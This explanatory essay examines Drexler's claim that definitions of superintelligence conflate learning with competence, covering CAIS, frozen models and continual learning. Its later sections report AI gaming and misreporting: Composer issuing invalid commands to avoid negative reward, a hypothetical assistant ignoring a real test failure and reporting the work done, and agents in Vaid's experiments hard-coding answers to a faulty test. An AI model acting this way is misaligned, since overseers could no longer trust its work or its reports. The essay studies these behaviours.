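# Drexler's thesis that definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence

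## The definitions Drexler criticised and the report in which he did so

Writers usually define superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level, by performance across nearly all intellectual tasks. In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his earlier work on nanotechnology, argued that these definitions conflate the capacity to learn with the ability to perform tasks. He concluded that AI could keep learning and developing new capabilities without taking the form of a single agent that can do everything.

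Drexler makes the argument in three pages of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a much longer report that is mostly about how advanced AI is likely to develop and what form it will take. He criticises the definitions given by I. J. Good and Nick Bostrom.

### Two definitions in terms of performance

Good was a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper that grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition depends only on how well the machine performs compared with people, regardless of how it acquired its abilities or whether it is still acquiring new ones.

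Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, including designing machines. He famously inferred that an ultraintelligent machine would be better at this than people are. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion".

Good discusses learning in his paper, but not in his definition. He expected the first such machine to contain a large artificial neural network, to learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, and to need teaching much as a child does. He also remarked in passing that people sometimes define intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances, but he did not include that idea in his own definition.

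Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Drexler later wrote his report. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied the definition that Drexler called standard. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats it, tentatively defining a superintelligence as any intellect that goes far beyond "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". An earlier version, in Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), was a little stricter because it required the machine to outdo the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. Both versions define superintelligence by performance, as Good's definition did.

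In a longer passage from the book, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), Bostrom added that his definition is "noncommittal about how the superintelligence is implemented". Taken literally, the definition does not require a machine to learn while it works or to have goals. However, the phrase "any intellect" suggests a single thing with all the abilities inside it, and Drexler read both Good and Bostrom as describing distinct, highly competent entities.

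There were practical reasons to define machine intelligence by performance. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013, they found it unclear what "intelligence" consists of or whether anyone could measure it on a single scale, so they defined it by "behavioral ability". They described high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how soon afterwards machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The 170 respondents gave a median probability of 10% for within two years and 75% for within thirty. Much of the appeal of such definitions is that forecasters can answer questions like this without a theory of how the machine works.

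### The agent that learns, acts and improves itself

Drexler objected partly to the wording of the definitions and partly to a picture that he thought had become associated with it. In that picture, a single machine learns from its own experience, acts in the world on what it has learned, and rewrites itself to become more capable, until it surpasses people at everything.

Bostrom's 2009 essay contains a clear example, though Drexler did not single it out. In one scenario, a "seed AI" that is advanced enough, and easy enough to modify, uses its intelligence to make a smarter version of itself. The smarter version does the same, each cycle runs faster than the last, and radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or even hours. In Good's looser account, the intelligence explosion comes mostly from machines designing other machines, although he also suggested that a machine could gradually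 improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

A definition by performance could encourage this picture. Learning and AI research are both intellectual activities. If a superintelligence must beat people at virtually every such activity, and if it is a single entity, then the same entity performs tasks, learns and does AI research.

Drexler (2018), in a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, offered a historical explanation. When people first thought about advanced AI, they had no examples to study, so they abstracted heavily from the intelligent systems they knew, human beings acting in the world. The result was the rational agent, a decision-maker that chooses whatever actions best serve its goals. This model left out human psychology but kept the role that a mind plays in a person's life.

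In the report Drexler listed the assumptions that he thought had come along with it. Writers commonly supposed that advanced AI systems would

- exist as individuals,
- learn from individual experience,
- develop by modifying themselves,
- exist continuously, and
- pursue goals in the world at large.

These assumptions are all more or less true of animals. Drexler granted that the assumptions were "far from universal" among people who studied the subject. He called Good's intelligence explosion a general and plausible idea, but he objected to the belief that it needs a self-transforming agent to drive it.

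### A Go program in training and in use

Drexler contrasted this picture with neural networks, and his argument relies on a routine fact about how developers make and use them. A program that plays the board game Go illustrates this fact. In the 2018 talk, Drexler used one such program, DeepMind's AlphaZero, as his example of a system already superintelligent in a narrow domain. The explanation below slightly simplifies the real methods.

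The core of the program is a neural network, a large mathematical function that takes a board position and gives a score for each possible move. The scores depend on the network's weights, the numbers inside it, of which there may be millions. These numbers are random at the start, so the program's first moves make no sense.

Training turns the random numbers into useful ones. The program plays a game against a copy of itself, and when the game ends, the winning side receives a reward of +1 and the losing side −1. Separate software, the learning algorithm, then changes the weights very slightly so that the winner's moves become more likely in similar positions and the loser's moves less likely. This repeats over an enormous number of games. The method is called reinforcement learning because a numerical reward steers the changes.

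At some point the developers stop training the model, save its weights to a file, and release copies to play against people. This later use of the model is called deployment. For each position, the network computes its scores and the program makes a move. The program may look many moves ahead, and it can handle positions that no one has ever seen. But it receives no reward at the end of the game, and no algorithm changes its weights, even after a bad loss. A model in this condition is called a frozen model. If the developers want a stronger player, they go back to training and release a new version.

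The program plays Go at a superhuman level but learns nothing lasting while it plays. Drexler argued more generally that rewards shape behaviour during training and "play no role in performance" afterwards, and that each released version of an AI system "can be a fixed, stable software object". He even criticised the ordinary phrase "agents learning", pointing out that in standard reinforcement learning the algorithm that learns performs no actions, and the trained agent that acts learns nothing by acting.

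Go is an easy case because its rules never change, so a program that mastered the game last year doesn't need to learn anything new to stay competent. Many other kinds of work require keeping up with new information.

### The report and its readers

*Reframing Superintelligence* appeared in January 2019 as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that studied large-scale risks to humanity until it closed in 2024. Drexler worked there across the hall from Bostrom. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who chaired Drexler's doctoral committee, had told him to write up his ideas when the two discussed AI safety around 1990. Drexler described the gap that followed as "decades of procrastination".

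Between December 2016 and November 2018, Drexler released a series of Google Docs, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers, and the report collects them in forty numbered sections. As a result, the sections overlap and the same claim recurs under several headings. Drexler apologised in the preface for making only a modest effort to harmonise the terminology. The table of contents consists mainly of full sentences, each stating the claim of its section, so a reader can get the outline of the argument from it alone.

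Drexler previewed these ideas for a wider audience in his 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference in London. He had already given similar talks at OpenAI, DeepMind and his own institute. He kept the formal part short and spent most of the session on questions, but he did distinguish learning from competence (the ability to perform a task well now, whether or not the performer is still learning). He called treating action as if it entailed learning a "very fundamental" confusion about what intelligence means.

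Drexler devoted section 2 of the report (pages 37 to 39) to the distinction between learning and competence. It falls between a section on the automation of AI research and one that recommends thinking about AI in terms of services. Drexler quoted Good's definition, said that Bostrom's paralleled it, and objected that people call a child intelligent for learning and an expert intelligent for performing. In the rest of the section, he applied the point to machines and to the problem of controlling them.

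Drexler relied on section 2 more than its length or the abstract suggests. It takes up three of the report's roughly 200 pages, and the abstract lists "learning vs. competence" among its further topics. But in his overview Drexler referred readers to the section on two large questions: whether a general learning algorithm would produce a system with general competence, and whether human learning is a good model for AI development. Later sections also refer back to it, including one on agents that train in human-like environments. In his conclusions to the overview, he repeated the criticism and attributed the conflation to people having taken human learning as their model for machine learning.

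Drexler's report is long and loosely organised, so readers needed a summary. Rohin Shah posted one under the same title, Shah's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), in the month the report came out. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much discussion of AI risk takes place. Shah was then a doctoral student in AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, and later joined DeepMind. He focused on the early sections, which he thought mattered most for the core model, and added some objections about systems that learn in use and the advantages of a single large system. The post drew 77 comments. In one, Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI safety, recalled that Drexler's drafts had been circulating "semi-privately" and that Drexler had apparently not wanted their existence publicly known. The report's preface describes the same documents as "widely-read". Both descriptions may be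 accurate if the drafts reached a small group who read them closely.

### AI services, CAIS and AGI agents

Three of Drexler's terms run through the whole debate.

An AI service is an AI system that delivers bounded results for some task with bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's favourite example was translation, where the task ends once the system has produced the text in another language. The bounds limit the task but not the system's knowledge. A translator with a deep understanding of history, chemistry and human motives would translate better, and Drexler had no objection to it having such knowledge. The client may be a person or another program. In a self-driving car, for example, the program that recognises objects provides a service to the program that plans the route. Some services are also agents. A self-driving car makes plans and acts on them, but its task ends when the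 passenger arrives.

Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, is Drexler's model of general intelligence as a growing collection of such services, including services that develop new ones. If no existing service could do a task, development services would work out what the person requesting it wanted, then design a system, train or assemble it, test it and put it to use. The collection as a whole would be general, so no single service would have to do everything. Drexler wrote that the C in CAIS is in effect equivalent to the G in AGI, artificial general intelligence. He often called the services "asymptotically" comprehensive, though he admitted to the London audience that he was probably abusing the word. He meant that the range of tasks, and the level of skill at each, would keep rising towards any limit one might name.

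Drexler uses the term "AGI agent" for a single, autonomous, self-modifying system with general abilities and goals in the world. An AGI agent both develops new abilities and uses them, whereas CAIS separates development from use. The word "agent" alone does not distinguish the two, since CAIS also includes agents. Drexler avoided calling his own model simply "AGI" because when people say AGI, he told the London audience, "they mean AGI agent".

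## Learning capacity and competence as separate properties

Drexler argued for the separation in four steps, starting with the way people use the word "intelligent".

1. People call a child intelligent because the child learns quickly, although it can't yet do anything at a high level. They call an expert intelligent because the expert performs well, whether or not the expert still learns quickly.
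2. The two properties can come apart in one person. If a drug or a neurological defect stopped a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories, the scientist might still solve hard problems, and people would still recognise the intelligence.
3. AI developers separate the two as standard practice, because they can train a system and then release a fixed version of it.
4. In reinforcement learning, rewards shape behaviour during training, and the trained system then performs without receiving any.

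Drexler concluded that learning capacity and competence are distinct, and that a definition based on adult competence fails to capture what people mean by intelligence. The two properties can still be closely related, as height and weight are, because his argument requires only that a system can have a great deal of one and little of the other.

Drexler's first step oversimplifies how people ordinarily speak. Adults often judge how well a child can learn by the child's performance on an unfamiliar problem. They are also less impressed by an expert's performance if they know that it took extensive drilling. In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the OpenAI co-founder Sutskever imagined two students who enter programming contests. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well.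 Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. The example supports Drexler's distinction, since people with similar results can differ greatly in their ability to learn, but it also suggests that people care about learning capacity in experts as well as in children.

### Experts with amnesia

Drexler offered the scientist without memory as a thought experiment and cited no real cases. Several exist, and they support him only in part.

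A sleeping drug has come close to producing the condition he described. In the Los Angeles Times article *Jet-Lag Medicine Plus Alcohol Can Make for a Forgettable Experience*, the neurologist Harold Morris described three fellow neurologists who flew from New York to Europe for a scientific meeting. Each took triazolam with some alcohol, though not enough to get drunk. They changed currency and found their way around foreign cities, but the next day they couldn't remember any of it. Morris advised people in that state not to plan on "negotiating a peace treaty", and the tasks the neurologists managed were routine for experienced travellers and much easier than brilliant science.

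*Diazepam-induced amnesia* (1987) reported a similar pattern with a related drug. Increasing doses of diazepam impaired ten healthy volunteers' memory for new events but left their access to existing knowledge intact. The drug also impaired their attention, so its effects were not limited to learning.

Among people with brain injuries, the most promising case seems to be PM, a professional cellist left with severe amnesia by a brain infection in 2005. *Preservation of musical memory in an amnesic professional cellist* (Finke, Esfahani and Ploner, 2012) describes an examination of him at age 68. He couldn't name any German rivers or chancellors, and the only composer he could name was Beethoven, but he could still play the cello and sight-read unfamiliar music.

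PM is an imperfect example for Drexler because he could still learn music. The researchers played him pieces composed after 2005 and, 90 minutes later, asked him to tell them apart from similar pieces he hadn't heard. He got 77% right, against an average of 79% for a group of professional and amateur musicians. In comparable tests with faces and objects he scored 55% and 50%, while the comparison group scored above 90% on both. His injury impaired other kinds of memory but left him with his musical competence and at least some of his ability to learn music.

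A second musician, LSJ, had even less left of her hippocampus, the brain structure on which new memories mainly depend. *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage* (Valtonen, Gregory and colleagues, 2014) reports that an infection had destroyed all but 4% of the left hippocampus and all of the right one. She was a skilled amateur violist and could still sight-read at an advanced level, but she could not remember a piece moments after playing it. Despite this severe amnesia, she could still learn. The researchers composed three matched pieces and had her practise two of them. She improved on those two relative to the third, and the improvement was still there 14 days later, although she never realised that she was playing the same music again.

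LSJ's illness also damaged knowledge she already had. She had been a professional illustrator whose work appeared on covers of The New Yorker. In *Profound loss of general knowledge in retrograde amnesia*, Gregory, McCloskey and Landau (2014) found that she had lost knowledge even in fields where she had been an expert, such as famous paintings. Drexler's imaginary injury, by contrast, only blocks new memories.

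It is less clear whether such a person could still produce "brilliant solutions", as Drexler supposed. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* reviews evidence that patients with hippocampal amnesia describe imaginary events in a fragmented way, and it links the hippocampus to creative thinking. But in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) found that such patients did about as well as healthy people on two tasks about how events might have gone differently. The patients could recombine elements of a story and change the order of events. Neither finding is a direct test of expert problem-solving.

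A bigger difficulty for Drexler's example arises over time. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* (Kumaran, Hassabis and colleagues, 2007) describes a doctoral student who suffered damage to both hippocampi after a short illness. Three years later his verbal IQ was 116 and his language, perception, planning and control were normal, but he had abandoned his doctorate because of his memory. Another patient, who had been a market trader for more than 20 years, also had a normal IQ but couldn't return to work for the same reason.

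An expert who cannot form new memories would struggle with a research project. Suppose such an expert spends a year trying to find out why a battery material degrades. Given a page of measurements, the expert may give an excellent diagnosis within hours. But when an experiment in March rules out the most natural explanation, the expert forgets the result and proposes the same explanation again in April. Detailed notes would help, but then the expert and the notes together would make up the system that learns.

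Learning and competence are easy to separate on a task that takes an hour, but on a task that takes months, much of what makes someone competent is the ability to learn along the way. Drexler's example shows that an expert can perform well without learning at every moment, but not that an expert could do so without learning anything over a whole project.

### How people and AI systems differ

Drexler's case for machines doesn't depend on amnesia, because developers can simply stop changing a network's weights. He set out the differences between people and AI systems in a table with four rows:

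| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Performing and learning | Unified | Separable |
| Experience | Individual, one event after another | Pooled from many systems, in parallel |
| Learning from experience | Inherent | Optional |
| Passing on knowledge | Teaching and study | Download |

LSJ fits the table's column for people rather well, because she kept learning from experience with hardly any hippocampus. This suggests that "inherent" is a good description. Her case supports the table better than it supports the thought experiment before it.

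Self-driving cars illustrate the column for AI systems. A human driver learns only from the roads he or she has driven and can pass on the skill only by teaching. A manufacturer can collect recordings from thousands of cars, train one new model on them, and send it to the whole fleet, so no car needs to learn while it drives. A car that has never driven in snow receives whatever the model learned from cars that have.

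Drexler's use of the word "learning" is somewhat ambiguous here. The child and the expert differ in their *capacity* to learn, whereas a released AI system and one in training differ in whether they are *currently* learning. Developers can train a better version of a frozen Go program, but a patient with amnesia has no such option. The frozen program therefore shows that performance doesn't require learning at the same time and in the same place, but not that the developers could have done without learning altogether.

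Drexler's point about rewards also holds for more recent models. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever said that a model in training may take hundreds of thousands of actions or steps of thought before it produces a solution, and that it learns nothing from the attempt until something grades the result. After training, it can solve a customer's problem without a grade.

A trained system may contain an estimate of future reward. AlphaZero, for example, learns from rewards in training to estimate which side is likely to win from a given position, and it uses that estimate to choose moves. Drexler's claim is still correct about the reward signal itself, which stops when training ends and no longer affects the system.

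In 2023 Drexler added that large language models strengthen his case because they can learn without acting. In the first stage of training, a model reads text that people have written and predicts each next word. The training software compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the model's weights. A model can learn a good deal of chemistry this way without doing an experiment or trying to achieve anything in the world. Predicting words is a task of a kind, but it is very different from the work that people later ask the model to do.

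That description covers less of the training process than it did in 2023. By November 2025 Sutskever was repeating a claim from Twitter that developers now spent more computing power on reinforcement learning than on this first stage. In reinforcement learning a model has to attempt tasks to learn, so training again combines action with learning. After its release, the model can still act without learning.

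### Whether Good and Bostrom conflated anything

These points establish the distinction fairly well, at least for machines. It's harder to show that Good and Bostrom overlooked it. They define superintelligence only by performance, so it is odd to accuse them of confusing performance with learning. At most, they leave learning out, and readers then assume that a machine that performs so well must also be learning as it goes.

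The definitions may already include learning. Good's definition covers intellectual activities, and learning a new subject is one of them, so a machine that played games, wrote and reasoned better than anyone but could never learn anything new would not meet it.

Drexler took much the same view of learning in the next section of his report, where one heading is "The ability to learn is a capability". He argued that people naturally treat learning to program as different in kind from programming a machine, because the learning happens inside an opaque skull. He saw no need for this division in software, where a system that develops a new ability can put it into a different system without changing itself. But if learning is a capability like any other, a definition that covers all capabilities also covers learning, which weakens the charge that the definition is missing something.

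Being good at developing new abilities is one competence among many, and a system can exercise the others without exercising that one. The two sections are compatible if the error is to infer that an intelligent system learns and changes whenever it acts. Drexler described this "tacit assumption" at the end of section 2, where he objected that it makes intelligent systems seem inherently changeable and so harder to control. This complaint is more precise than the one in the section's title, and it applies to a common picture of AI more than to anything that Good or Bostrom wrote into a definition.

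Bostrom's book also makes distinctions that count in his defence. It separates a superintelligence's direct reach, the tasks it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could achieve by building other systems. This is close to Drexler's point that a system can develop an ability without acquiring it itself. The book also devotes a chapter to different kinds of AI, including oracles, which only answer questions, and tools, which are meant to work like ordinary software, without goals of their own. Bostrom doubted that tools would be as safe as they sound, but he did not think every superintelligence had to be an agent acting freely in the world. However, these categories concern what a system does and what goals it has, and they do not directly address whether it learns while it works.

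Drexler also objects that the definitions fail to capture what people mean by intelligence. This objection has some force, but perhaps not much, because both authors wanted to define a level of ability that would matter greatly if machines reached it, not to explain the ordinary word.

### Two systems with the same total

Leaving learning out of a measurement has a drawback, as a hypothetical example shows. Two systems, A and B, face a task that is new to both, and each receives a score out of 100 on every trial. A scores 40 every time. B scores 10 on each of the first 20 trials, then works out how to do the task and scores 90 from then on.

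After 20 trials A has a total of 800 points and B has only 200. B then gains 50 points on A with every trial, and it catches up after 12 more. At trial 32 both have 1,280 points:

- A: 32 × 40 = 1,280
- B: (20 × 10) + (12 × 90) = 1,280

An examiner who adds up the scores will therefore prefer A if the test stops before trial 32 and B if it stops afterwards. At trial 32 the two tie, even though A has learned nothing and B is now more than twice as good at the task. Total scores therefore can't be used to distinguish competence from the capacity to learn.

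The scores on individual trials show that A was more competent at the start, B was more competent from trial 21 onwards, and only B showed any capacity to learn. If B were frozen after trial 20 so that it could no longer learn, it would still score 90. An employer should hire A for one short job but B for a long one.

### Definitions that include learning

Other writers have given learning a larger part in their definitions of intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) surveys definitions of advanced AI and sorts them partly by whether they concern systems that can already do tasks or systems that can learn to do them, which is very nearly Drexler's distinction.

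Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter published one of the best-known formal definitions in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, with a limit on the total reward in each. For each environment μ, V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so the factor in front of V gives simpler environments more weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that needs 20 bits has about one in a million. The formula multiplies each expected reward by its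 weight and adds up the results.

Learning raises an agent's score under Legg and Hutter's formula, just as it raised B's total, although no term in the formula stands for learning. The agent doesn't know beforehand which environment it is in, so to collect much reward across so many of them, it has to find out how each one works and adjust. Goldfeder and colleagues nevertheless objected that Legg and Hutter emphasised ability over adaptability. The formula also has the same limitation as the examiner. An agent like A does better in environments that give most of their reward at the start, while an agent like B does better in those that spread it over a long period, and the score doesn't show how much of the reward came from learning. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program.

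François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, sided more firmly with learning in 2019. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" across a range of tasks, taking into account the knowledge a system starts with, the experience it receives and how far the tasks differ from that experience. He was concerned that developers can produce a high level of skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or practice. Under his definition, A's steady 40 would count for less if A had already practised thousands of similar tasks. A frozen Go program's superhuman play would not in itself count as intelligence. Any credit would go to the process that trained the program, and that process would rate lower because it needed an enormous number of games.

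Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, proposed a definition close to Chollet's. A system has "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" if it can adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they cannot do. They measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills. They argued that this is more practical than measuring performance, because the tasks a system might do are endless and could never all be tested.

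Their measure still needs a standard of competence, because a tester has to decide when a system has acquired a skill. If people average 60 on the task given to A and B, B exceeds them at trial 21 and A never does. If people average only 30, A exceeds them on the first trial. Measured by speed alone, A then looks like the fastest possible learner, although it hasn't learned anything. To avoid this mistake, a tester has to ask, as Chollet did, what each system knew beforehand. Goldfeder and colleagues also left open which tasks count as useful, so the problem of choosing what to test partly remains.

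Sutskever applied the same idea to superintelligence. He told Patel that a human is not an AGI in the usual sense, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning (acquiring lasting knowledge or skills, in this case on the job). The first superintelligence might therefore resemble "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It would know rather little at first and would then learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever said yes.

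Sutskever's 15-year-old is a superhuman version of Drexler's intelligent child. It would not yet be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, because it could not outperform people in most fields. Unlike Drexler, Sutskever expected the same system to do the work and learn from it, through trial and error after its release, much as a new employee does.

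## Whether a deployed system stops learning

Drexler objected to picturing every intelligent system as changeable mainly on safety grounds. People can control a system more easily if its behaviour is predictable and stays within limits. A system that learned whenever it performed would be, as Drexler put it, "potentially unstable". Its behaviour might change after testing, whereas people who use a fixed version get exactly what the developers tested.

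Current safety testing depends heavily on a model's weights staying fixed after deployment, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). The paper describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests because it refuses to write malware. After deployment, CodeBot keeps adjusting its weights to satisfy its users. Some users object to its refusals by saying they are security professionals, which is usually true. After thousands of such conversations, CodeBot would refuse less often, even though nobody had attacked it or decided to relax the rules. The test results would then no longer describe the deployed model. If CodeBot's weights were frozen, the same conversations would not change the model.

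A frozen model can still be dangerous because it may have a serious flaw that the tests missed, and every copy will have the same flaw. But the flaw at least won't change while people look for it.

### Pooling the experience of many copies

A frozen system would soon fall behind without updates. Drexler proposed retraining it centrally on the pooled experience of many copies, as a car manufacturer can, and testing each new version before release.

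If N copies of a system work in parallel and pool their experience, they gather a given amount of it in 1/N of the time, and each copy bears 1/N of the cost of training. When Drexler wrote, Tesla was building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, a single car would need more than eleven years of nonstop driving to match their daily total.

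Drexler applied the same reasoning to mistakes. If developers correct each new error promptly after it first occurs, the probability that any particular car will make that error is at most 1/N. If the correction takes a month, thousands of cars may make the same mistake in the meantime, because they all run the same software.

Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, uses a very fast version of this process for its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights. The company then tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison conducted with real users, the process increased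 the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

The process also taught Composer some bad habits. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained an invalid command, and Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated rewards.

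Composer fits Drexler's description, since developers train each version centrally and test it before release. However, releasing a new version every five hours could produce more than thirty in a week, which leaves outside experts little time to examine any of them. The safety benefit of a fixed version depends on how long it stays fixed and how thoroughly someone tests it.

### Shah's objection

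Shah explained Drexler's point with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO adjusts the model's weights during training, much as in the Go example. After training, developers can run the model without PPO, and Shah said the model then "won't change that behavior at all".

Shah thought this didn't address the typical worry, an agent that learns or plans while it is in use. He mentioned online learning, in which the training algorithm keeps running after release, and learning to learn, in which training produces a model that is itself good at picking up new tasks. He also pointed out that even an ordinary trained policy (the rule by which a system chooses its actions) might do its own planning if it had access to external memory.

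Freezing a model's weights stops online learning, but a model that has learned to learn, or one that stores its plans, can still learn. Planning alone needn't change a system. A Go program, for example, looks ahead before every move and is unchanged afterwards. But if a system writes down a plan and reads it again the next day, its behaviour then depends on something that happened after its release.

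### Four ways behaviour can change

A language model's output depends on its weights and on its current input, or context, which may include instructions, the conversation so far and any files the model has opened. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, express this as

$$\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, c for the context, and π for the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. Freezing the model fixes θ, but c can still change.

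After release, a system's behaviour can change in at least four ways:

| What changes | Example | Do frozen weights rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, during use | The model adjusts its weights after each correction | Yes |
| The current input (in-context learning) | The model copies a date format from earlier in the conversation | No |
| Stored notes or memory | The model reads on Tuesday what it wrote on Monday | No |
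| The version | The company replaces the model with a retrained one | No, though each version is fixed |

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* uses "frozen" more strictly, to describe a system that doesn't adapt at all from one turn of a conversation to the next. By that standard, an ordinary chatbot with fixed weights isn't frozen. Drexler's argument about released software shows only that the weights can stay fixed.

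Suppose a programmer spends a week using a coding assistant with frozen weights. The assistant keeps a notes file, which the surrounding software adds to its context at the start of each session.

On Monday the assistant spends forty minutes finding out that a project's tests won't run until the test database is started, and it writes that down. On Tuesday it reads the note and has the tests running within a minute. On Wednesday the programmer explains how the team names its files, and the assistant notes the convention and follows it from then on. On Thursday the payment test fails because of a network fault, and the assistant notes that this test is unreliable and can be ignored. On Friday the test fails again, this time because the assistant has introduced a bug. It follows its note, ignores the failure and reports that the work is finished.

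The assistant's weights are the same on Friday as on Monday, but it has become faster, better suited to the team, and wrong about the payment test. If the programmer deletes the notes file, the assistant loses all these changes. If the company releases a new model over the weekend, that model will read the old notes on Monday and may make the same mistake.

The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) defines a system as continually learning during use if information persists and affects its later behaviour, whether that information is in the weights or in another store the system can write to. By this definition, the assistant and its notes together are a continually learning system even though the model is frozen, like the amnesic expert with detailed notes.

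Notes have an important safety advantage over weights, because people can read and correct them. The programmer can find the sentence about the payment test and delete it. If the assistant had learned the same thing through changes to its weights, nobody would know how to remove it reliably, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out.

### Continual learning in 2026

In early 2026 Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reported that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, although labs were trying to build one. Several products already had memory features that carried information about a user into new sessions.

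Labs have good reasons to keep the weights frozen. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, if a model changed every time a user gave it feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and well-meaning ones would probably make it forget some of its original training. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning after release is the loss of certification rather than the computing time, since every benchmark report and safety review refers to one particular set of weights.

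But research on changing a model's weights during use is growing quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), another survey, found 87 papers on it and described the division between training and use as giving way to learning on a range of timescales.

Mirtaheri and colleagues compared learning through weights with learning through context. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small language model, 109 tasks in four settings. It had to fix bugs in one software project, organise files through simulated apps, take measurements in a simulated laboratory, and repair faulty queries to one database. The researchers scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier ones. Average success rates were as follows, using the best of the four methods they tried for keeping past attempts in the context:

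| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Frozen weights, no record of earlier tasks | 28.8% |
| Weight updates by reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Frozen weights, past attempts kept in the context | 49.4% |
| Past attempts in the context and weight updates | 51.6% |

The frozen model with a record of its past attempts improved by about 21 percentage points, compared with 8 for the model that changed its weights. This result supports Shah's objection, since freezing the weights ruled out the weaker of the two ways of learning. On the database tasks, however, the record encouraged the model to submit answers more and more often without first running a query to check them. Adding weight updates restored much of the checking.

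A frozen model with a memory may still be unable to learn some things a person could learn on the job. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested leading models in *Continual Learning Bench* and found that they often relied too much on what they had just seen or failed to reuse what they had learned. Systems built to manage memory did worse than models that simply kept past experience in their context. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), methods that changed only the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Reinforcement learning during use was best at keeping up with changing facts, though it was sensitive to errors in the rewards. The evidence for learning over a series of related tasks is therefore stronger than for learning over months of varied work.

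### Cheating with fixed weights

A frozen model can also pick up bad behaviour from its context. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to test whether cheating spreads between them. Every agent used a released model with fixed weights, and Vaid also kept the version and settings of the OpenAI models constant. Any difference between groups given the same model therefore had to come from their instructions and what they read.

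Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions prohibited agents from writing code to satisfy particular tests and required them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat, for example, by writing a program that gave the wrong answer whenever it received the faulty test's input.

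Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, and 94% of those that saw a cheat marked "accepted" cheated too.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of seeing the cheat, because agents also read in the team instructions that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. That sentence encouraged cheating even when the record was empty. An experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record gives a fairer comparison. A single example still had a very large effect, raising the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96%.

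Vaid also tested whether the behaviour lasted by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so little of the effect carried over through the notes.

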